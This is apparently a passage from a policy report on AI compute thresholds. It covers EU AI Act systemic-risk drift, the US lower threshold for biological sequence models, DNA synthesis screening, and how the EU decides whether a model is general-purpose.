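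A scaffold can make a system more capable and autonomous without changing the model's parameters or training compute. Suppose a company uses a language model that finds the right fix for a software fault 30 per cent of the time. In a chat window, the programmer gets one suggestion and has to test it. The company then adds a scaffold that runs the tests automatically and, if they fail, asks the model to try again, up to five attempts in all. If the attempts were independent and the tests perfectly reliable, the chance of success would rise to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller because the model would repeat some of its mistakes, but the system would still find more of the fixes and could install them without a programmer.

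Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, thought the EU rules could cover a company that adds a scaffold to someone else's model. Under the Commission's one-third rule, published three months later, such a company does not become the provider of a new model.

Heim suggests that regulators account for scaffolds and similar improvements indirectly, by setting the compute threshold according to what finished products can do. They could also lower it by about a factor of ten as a buffer against later improvements. This buffer allows for the expected gains from good tools, but a closely supervised agent and an unsupervised one built on the same model would still fall on the same side of the threshold.

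### How a fixed threshold drifts

If the compute used to train leading models keeps rising, more models will cross a fixed threshold every year. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning first estimated the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go into training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took most of the compute (about 90 per cent in 2023). They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a median and a range containing 90 per cent of the results.

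| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by end of year | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

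By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning. Less than a year earlier, Cohere had complained that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds.

The forecast reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is a weak check because the method uses data from those years. Its figure for the end of 2024, 23 models above 10^25, is close to Epoch's count of 24. Kumar and Manning warn that their database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But some models above the threshold may never be offered in Europe, which would reduce the number the EU has to supervise. A separate forecast by Erben and colleagues, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

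Because of this drift, the Commission has more notifications and exemption requests to check each year, while the models nearest the threshold fall further behind the leading models.

### Whether to move the EU's threshold

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, since the abilities that worried legislators in 2023 now take less compute. But they also let smaller companies train such models, and a lower threshold would put more start-ups and academics under rules meant for the largest firms. Experience may show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or society may learn to defend itself against them, and either would justify a higher threshold.

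Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends largely on its purpose, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. It should rise with the leading models if the aim is to see new abilities as they first appear, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to supervise every model above a certain level of ability. Heim finds support for the first aim in the AI Act, which compares a model with "the most advanced" ones. Heim argues that legislators would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models of that date.

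Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also propose reviewing it twice a year. They want to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but a single increase would not achieve that for long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and 47 a year later.

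A threshold tied to the largest training run would be steadier. The median forecast is that a threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But a company's duties would then depend on its competitors. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be covered in March and exempt in June if a rival released a 10^27 FLOP model in between. Kumar and Manning add that the choice of threshold should depend on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else.

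Raising the threshold is a particular problem for agents because the models most likely to drop out are those that owe their abilities to low-compute later training or run-time reasoning, and the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that these can be the better agents. Erben and colleagues foresee a version of this problem in which developers reuse old base models and improve them with little extra compute. They argue that lowering the threshold to catch such models would also bring in many ordinary ones and still fail to identify the leading models reliably.

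In a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose identifying the most capable models by a combined score on standard tests, updated every six months. The tests they name, such as GPQA-diamond for science questions and HumanEval for short programs, measure knowledge and problem-solving. The combined score would measure capability more directly than training compute does, but would still reveal little about how a model behaves over many steps with tools.

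The Commission has not settled whether to change the compute threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk moved down the list.

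Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of additional models were about to cross it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave providers of high-risk systems more time but left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

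## Lower compute thresholds for models trained on biological sequence data

Applying one compute threshold to every kind of model assumes that dangerous abilities appear at about the same scale in all of them. Executive Order 14110 made one exception, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". It set their threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold of 10^26.

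The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies above either threshold to report to the federal government on current and planned training, protection against attackers, ownership of the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until official guidance on such tests existed, companies also had to report any tests of whether their models made biological weapons easier to obtain. They did not need permission to train or release a model. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

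It was unclear which biological models the order covered. The lower threshold applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^23 operations, but the reporting duty was for developers of "dual-use foundation models". According to Commerce's proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), the order's definition of that term required at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), thought a model had to meet both the definition and the technical conditions. On that reading, a protein model could be too narrow to fall under the reporting duty, however much compute its training used. Commerce never settled the question in a final rule, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

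### What the models learn

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid, each with its own letter. Sequence data are these chains written out as text. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that public databases held about seven billion protein sequences, most of them inferred from DNA or RNA.

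A biological sequence model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from sentences. In one common method, the developer hides part of a sequence and trains the model to fill it in. To do this well, the model has to learn patterns, such as which amino acids tend to occur together in working proteins. Scientists use the trained model to predict a protein's shape, estimate whether a mutation is harmful, or propose new proteins for medicines. The same capabilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

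The order gave no reason for the 10^23 threshold, but the size of biological models at the time suggests one. The largest that Epoch found took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model three years older, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no biological models. Heim accepts that some models trained with little compute may carry significant risk. A protein model also uses all of its compute on proteins, while a language model spreads its compute over every subject people write about.

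### Which models crossed the line

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (BioMap and Tsinghua University) | Proteins | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3, largest version (EvolutionaryScale) | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| Evo 2, largest version (Arc Institute) | DNA | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |
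| ESM3, open version | Proteins | 1.4 billion | About 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^22 | A fifteenth to a seventh |
| Galactica-120B (Meta) | Mostly scientific text | 120 billion | More than 10^23 | Above it, but not "primarily" biological |

The Evo 2 figure comes from applying the European Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, to the 9.3 trillion DNA letters the model was trained on. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, but that figure must belong to the largest. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens the paper reports, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21, and scaling the published figure down in proportion to parameter count gives about 1.5 × 10^22.

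The correction matters because anyone can download the small version of ESM3, while the two larger ones are available only through EvolutionaryScale's service, which has safety filters. The order's threshold would therefore have covered a version with safety filters and missed the open one, although Qureshi and colleagues consider the core functions of all three versions the same.

The threshold also applied for only a short time. The only model that Epoch found above it in early 2024, xTrimoPGLM, was Chinese, whereas Commerce was collecting information from US companies. Evo 2 came out a month after the order was revoked. Its training would have fallen in the reporting period, but the duty applied to "companies" and the Arc Institute is a non-profit. Of the three models above the threshold, only ESM3 was clearly subject to the reporting duty.

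Epoch found that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, the largest would have passed the general threshold of 10^26 operations around the end of 2025. But Evo 2, released in early 2025, used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM, which finished training in mid-2023. It remained a factor of 45 below the threshold.

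### What is known about the hazard

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Their ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that the scheme simplifies practical barriers such as obtaining materials and laboratory access. They also report that one group of researchers considers current biological tools unlikely to add much real-world risk, while others expect AI to help attackers significantly.

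The best evidence of what such models can do is an experiment reported in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The viruses cannot infect people, but *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US research organisation RAND, treats this kind of result as a warning sign. Because expert teams did the work, the experiment is weak evidence of how much the models would help an amateur.

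Safeguards are also less developed for biological models than for chatbots. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that safety techniques for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. One likely reason is that a chatbot can learn to refuse a request written in words, while a protein model receives only a fragment of a sequence, with no stated purpose. Some developers leave sensitive data, such as virus sequences, out of the training set. The review suggests using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to check whether a dangerous ability is gone.

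### Objections to the line

The biological threshold leaves a large gap because it covers only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Epoch notes that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, so it could include every known protein sequence without being mainly biological. Seven billion proteins averaging 250 amino acids each would come to 1.75 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the total. Such a model would use a hundred times the compute set by the biological threshold but be exempt from it, and it would still fall below the general threshold. Galactica-120B was a real model of this kind, trained on biological databases as well as scientific text. Epoch thinks such mixed models may match or exceed the capabilities of smaller, purely biological ones.

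A rule could close much of this gap by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences and dropping the word "primarily". The mixed model in the example would then count as using about 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the threshold. The developer would have to record how much compute each part of the training run used, but it knows the composition of its own training data.

The objection that small models may matter more than large ones is harder to answer. Epoch AI finds that leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The specialised models use less compute because they are designed differently, and they are not necessarily less useful. Fine-tuning on well-chosen genetic data adds to the problem, as fine-tuning does with small language models.

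Defenders of the threshold can reply that scale still helps. xTrimoPGLM beat a smaller protein model from Meta, ESM2-15B, on most benchmark tasks, so a compute threshold does cover many of the strongest general tools for biology. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 would not have solved the problem of small models. Epoch counted more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the existing threshold, so the change would have added many academic projects and might still have missed the open version of ESM3.

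Cost is another reason for caution. At the rental prices Heim assumed, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which put the biological threshold, but not the general one, within reach of a well-funded university laboratory. The order spared such laboratories some of the reporting burden by applying to companies, but an equally capable model from a university might then go unreported. Still, the order only required reporting, so a false alarm did little harm.

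### Data as the trigger

Another approach is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that biological models depend heavily on large amounts of relevant data. Biological data are expensive to produce and take expertise, whereas AI itself is becoming easier to obtain, so the data may be easier to govern. The paper proposes classifying the data most likely to enable misuse, placing legal and technical controls on that small part, and keeping almost everything else openly accessible.

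A trigger based on training data would be more precise than a compute threshold, which counts training on plant proteins the same as training on pathogens. In UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, about 97 per cent of entries come from cellular organisms and 2 per cent from viruses, only some of which cause disease. A data trigger would also apply to small models and to fine-tuning. But controls come too late for sequences that are already public and copied around the world. The paper also acknowledges that past data rules have been cumbersome for researchers. Data controls would probably work best for new, unpublished experimental results.

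### What followed the order

No federal rule has replaced the reporting duty. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight as voluntary. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biological models. They define catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with biological weapons, but developers have to consider that risk only above the threshold, and Evo 2 is far below it.

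US investment rules still include a compute threshold for biological models. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) restricts American investment in certain technologies in countries of concern. According to a chart by the law firm Pillsbury, the rules prohibit certain deals with developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if they used "primarily biological sequence data". Deals involving any system above 10^23 require notification. The biological threshold is only ten times lower than the general one, and a deal involving a model trained with as much compute as xTrimoPGLM would require notification but would not be banned. These rules also use the word "primarily", which leaves the same gap.

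US research funding rules mostly don't restrict biological AI models. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create an agent designed this way. A new interagency group will monitor AI in biology.

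Most of the recent effort has gone into DNA synthesis, where companies turn digital sequences into physical material. Suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check the customer. Executive Order 14110 called for a screening framework, which the government published in 2024, making compliance a condition of federal research funding. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* From October 2027, when the policy takes full effect, federally funded life scientists may buy only from certified suppliers, which must use verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA). The rules also cover benchtop machines that make DNA in laboratories.

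Screening works regardless of which model produced a design, so it avoids the disputes over the word "primarily" and over small models. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by all suppliers that sell to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter calling for such legislation.

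American rules alone would not cover foreign suppliers. About 34 per cent of DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and customers could send their orders to whichever country is most lenient. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards. A newly designed sequence may also not resemble anything on a screening list, so NTI wants the government to test screening software against AI-designed sequences too.

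In the EU, ESM3's largest version and Evo 2 exceed the Commission's 10^23 FLOP mark for general-purpose models, but in practice they fall outside that category because they do not generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model, since the Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences.
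- It could revise its guidelines to recognise models that do many distinct tasks within one field, without new legislation.
- Parliament and the member states could amend the Act so that a model can count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could add biological models to its export controls, which cover some biotechnology but not model parameters or software.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. Amending the Act would be more robust but slow, and export controls would do little about misuse inside the EU.

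### A hazard in one domain

The US biological threshold uses the type of training data to identify the hazard and compute only to separate larger models from smaller ones. It doesn't depend on generality, so it can cover a model that can't hold a conversation or write code, provided that the order's broader definition doesn't exclude it.

Agency also plays almost no part in the risk from ESM3, which is that someone could misuse its output. The model takes an incomplete protein and returns a completed one. It doesn't choose a goal, order materials or run an experiment, and a person has to carry out every step that could hurt anyone.

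That separation is weaker when an agent uses a biological model as a tool. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that coordinate research over many steps and automated laboratories that carry out part of the design, build and test cycle. The lower biological threshold would apply to the sequence model inside such a system, but not to the language model that selects what to design next or to the permissions that let it send the result to a laboratory. A DNA synthesis rule would at least require the supplier to screen the order, whether a scientist or an agent placed it.

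## How the law decides that a model is general-purpose

ESM3 and Evo 2 fall outside the EU's rules for AI models because of what they produce, not because of their training compute. The AI Act's duties for model providers, including the extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, apply only to general-purpose AI models, so a developer first has to determine whether its model is one. Article 3(63) of the Act defines the term, recitals 97 to 99 explain the definition, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a working test.

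### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) combines several conditions, an illustration and an exception.

- "An AI model". The Act defines an AI system but not a model.
- "Trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision the data supply their own answers. A language model predicts the next word of a text and compares its guess with the actual word, so nobody has to label anything. The word "including" comes before this phrase, so it describes a typical case, and a model trained in another way can also qualify.
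- "Significant generality" and the ability to perform competently "a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 97 treats these as the key characteristics, but neither the article nor the recital puts a number on "significant", "competently" or "wide". The answer also depends on how one counts tasks. Translating contracts from 24 languages could be one task or 24, and Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, note that the choice of what to call a task also determines what a wide range means.
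- "Regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A download, an online service and a physical copy all count. The form of release can change the duties, since providers of free open-source models without systemic risk need not write the technical documentation, but it doesn't change the classification.
- Suitability for "a variety of downstream systems or applications". A developer might use cryptographic checks to lock a broadly capable model into a single device, such as a robot, and could then argue that the model does not meet this condition.
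- An exception for research, development and prototyping before the model reaches the market. The European Commission reads "market" broadly here. A company that never sells its model has still placed it on the market if it uses the model in processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

"Competently" is a condition on capability and "wide range" is a condition on generality. Agency and autonomy do not appear in the definition.

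The recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, add two rough indicators. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

### The Commission's working test

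A developer can't easily check its model against words like "significant", and the Commission considered it unworkable to list every task a model must perform. Its guidelines instead use an "indicative criterion". The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (writing, speech or computer code), images from text, or video from text.

The compute figure comes from recital 98. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one number that small developers can estimate fairly easily. By the Commission's formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens. To check that this is realistic, the Commission estimated the compute of eight existing models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Seven were at or above 10^23 FLOP, the highest at 6.5 × 10^23.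 The model with 3.8 billion parameters was the only one below, so a model can have almost four times the one billion parameters in recital 98 and still fall short of the compute threshold.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, the consultation working paper would also have made the test a rebuttable presumption, which is stronger than an indicative criterion. The Commission explained in a footnote that it raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, because several of its original reference models below that level had been trained by universities and non-profits purely for research, and so did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. This reason concerns who trains small models, not how general they are. A company's model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP is as general as a university's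 model of the same kind, and the higher threshold excludes both.

Even so, the category is much larger than the systemic-risk class. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute, and possibly 126 more. Only about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP that spring.

The test gives language priority because the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission accepts that image and video models are usually narrower, but includes them because a model that can depict whatever a user describes can serve many purposes, which is the argument of recital 99.

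In exceptional cases, a model can meet the criterion but lack the generality to count as general-purpose, or miss it but be general enough to qualify. Developers make this assessment themselves. The guidelines set out a formal procedure for contesting a classification only for systemic-risk models.

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers using it the most suitable approach "at present". It is looking for other criteria that small companies could apply, and may consider benchmark results in future. It has promised to review the guidelines when technology or experience requires it.

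The European Commission had not revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* by late August 2026, when their page still offered the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April and July 2026, but describes the same 10^23 threshold. The April document may be a set of questions and answers from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

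### The Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten imaginary models. One, a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that is poor at most tasks, is out of scope. The other nine were all trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| What the developer trains the model on or for | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text, mostly from the internet | Yes | Likely |
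| Transcribing speech | Yes | Not if it is narrow |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | Not if it is narrow |
| Sharpening images | Yes, according to the Commission | Not if it is narrow |
| Repairing damaged images | Yes, according to the Commission | Not if it is narrow |
| Music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | Not if it is narrow |
| Sound effects, with incoherent speech | Yes | Not if it is narrow |
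| Playing chess or video games | No, because of its output | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No, because of its output | No |

Compute is the same for all nine of these models, so it can't explain why only one is likely to be general-purpose. Of the other eight, two don't meet the output condition and six are too narrow.

The speech transcription model outputs text and used ten times the threshold amount of compute, so it meets the criterion. But it is not general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it does competently. Similarly, the music model can sing words, but Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the user has to supply the lyrics. For all six models, the developer still has to judge whether the model can do enough different things, which is the judgement the criterion was meant to simplify.

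The two image models fit the criterion badly because it covers images generated from text, whereas a model that sharpens a photograph starts from another image. The Commission nevertheless treats both as meeting the criterion, then excludes them as too narrow, so neither counts as general-purpose either way.

The European Commission noted in an earlier set of answers that a model developed or fine-tuned to be especially good at one task may still be general-purpose. A language model tuned for programming, for example, can probably still write letters and answer questions about history.

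### The game-playing model

The chess or video-game model is the only one of the ten that clearly acts, and Reid and colleagues count chess engines as agents. The Commission excludes the game-playing model because of its output and its narrow set of tasks. It excludes the weather model for the same reasons, even though that model only produces a forecast for people to act on. Whether a model is an agent therefore doesn't affect its classification.

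More compute would not bring the game-playing model into scope either, because the 10^25 FLOP presumption applies only to models that are already general-purpose. A narrow game-playing model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still create no duties under this part of the Act. This is sensible for a harmless chess model, but the Commission's reasoning does not depend on harmlessness and would also exclude a model trained only to steer drones or trade shares. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) accepts that even a model at the frontier of capability could in principle be too narrow for the definition. A system built around a narrow model is still an AI system and may be subject to duties because of its use.

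Some models are harder to classify than a chess model or a chatbot. A model that controls a household robot, for example, might follow spoken orders to fold laundry, load a dishwasher or fetch a parcel. It performs many distinct tasks, but it outputs movements, so it does not meet the Commission's criterion. It could count as general-purpose only under the exception for unusually general models, and the guidelines give no example of a model that qualifies under it.

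### General-purpose systems and AI agents

Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. Recital 100 adds that people may use such a system directly or integrate it into other systems, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) explains. A chat assistant for the general public is a clear case. If an airline used the same model in a program that only rebooks cancelled flights, the model would still be general-purpose, but the airline's system would not. A system made up entirely of narrow models, such as one for transcription, one for maps and one for chess, would not meet the definition either, however many purposes it served. A general-purpose system can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a sensitive use.

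The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that receives and processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. The Commission says an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model and is typically an AI system, because it usually has some kind of interface. It says it can hardly be more precise than "typically", because the law does not define "agent" and people use the term for different things. It concludes that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover agents.

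The rules for models and the rules for systems can therefore both apply to an agent built on a language model. Nannini and colleagues point out that the model and the agent are then two regulated objects, which may belong to two companies with different duties. A game-playing agent contains no general-purpose model, so it is not typical in the Commission's sense, and only the rules for systems can apply to it.

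The definition of an AI system covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so an agent that asks permission for every step and one that never asks both qualify. But the definition attaches no extra duties to more autonomy. Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a special category for agents as deliberate, because a definition based on function does not need rewriting each time designs change. They argue that an agent's duties depend mainly on its field of use, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects.

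The rules that the Commission lists for agents mostly apply to other AI systems too:

- the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- the transparency rules, since 2 August 2026, for systems that interact with people or generate content
- the rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028, if the agent falls into that class

Whether a system is an agent matters under the transparency guidelines that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. According to Mayer Brown, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider isn't sure whether the agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. An agent's autonomy and use of tools can also affect whether the Commission designates the underlying model as posing a systemic risk.

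The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose replacing the proxy with a test of what a model can do. Their study gives their own opinion, not the Commission's. They start from 14 mental abilities, which earlier researchers had drawn up partly from a psychological theory of human intelligence. To keep the work manageable for developers, they reduce the list to four:

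- attention and search, such as finding the relevant clause in a long contract
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They then recommend ADeLe, an existing set of more than 16,000 test questions. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and human reviewers have checked the results. A long but simple arithmetic problem might rate low on reasoning and high on attention. The evaluator runs the model being tested on the questions, and its score for each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When testing one ability at a given level, the evaluator leaves out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, so that a model doesn't get a low reasoning score for failing to find a hidden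 detail.

The researchers also want to calibrate the scale against people, so that one person in a thousand could solve a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 could solve a question at level 5. Measuring level 5 directly would take around 100,000 participants, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating. Finally, an evaluator would combine the four scores by averaging them or by requiring a minimum score in, say, three of the four.

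The study includes average scores for 15 language models, calculated before any such calibration. The table compares eight of them with two possible cut-offs.

| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 3.0? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
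| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.85 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No |

The distilled model with 14 billion parameters has higher ability scores than a LLaMA model almost 30 times its size. A test of this kind would therefore detect small models that owe their abilities to distillation, which a compute threshold can miss. The scores also predict quite well which new questions a model will answer correctly.

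Choosing a cut-off is difficult, and Burden and colleagues leave it to the authorities. They suggest that 4.0 captures the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose and name GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o falls just below 4.0 in their own figures. A cut-off of 4.0 would also exclude the largest LLaMA model. By the Commission's formula, a model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP after about four trillion training tokens, fewer than most of the small models in the guidelines' annex used. The EU would then probably have to stop classifying one of its presumed systemic-risk models as general-purpose. At 3.0, GPT-4o and the LLaMA model both qualify, but GPT-3.5-Turbo does not, although it can translate, summarise and write code.

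That last result suggests that the score measures capability more than generality. Every model in the study is a language model with fairly even abilities, so different ways of averaging the scores rarely change a result by more than 0.1. The models differ in the difficulty of the questions they can answer rather than in the range of questions they can attempt. The study does not show how the method would score a model with uneven abilities. The score would still be a better guide than compute to whether a model performs "competently", though a developer would have to run thousands of questions instead of doing one multiplication.

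The method also gives little weight to agency. The 14 abilities include planning and acting, and sensorimotor interaction (sensing and moving in the physical world), but neither is among the four chosen for testing. Burden and colleagues recognise that the legal definition covers the ability to use capabilities to achieve a goal, and they expect the test questions to capture this because a model has to complete the tasks in them. They also admit that a different choice of abilities may be defensible. Before testing, however, the evaluator has to exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, such as one that only plays chess.

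## Designating systemic-risk models by criteria other than compute

The Commission can individually designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute does not exceed 10^25 FLOP. The model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities that the AI Act presumes in models above that threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, one of which includes the model's level of autonomy. Autonomy plays no part in the compute threshold or in the definition of a general-purpose model, so designation is the closest that the EU's rules for models come to a trigger based on how a model acts.

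### The seven criteria

The table follows the summary of the annex in *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a guide from RTR, the Austrian telecommunications regulator. The last column applies the terms used so far, plus reach, meaning how many people and businesses have access to the model.

| Point | What the Commission considers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Size |
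| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Size, and indirectly capability |
| (c) | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy use of training | Size |
| (d) | Types of input and output, the state of the art for each type, and special types such as biological sequences | Mostly generality, partly capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to | Capability, generality and agency |
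| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

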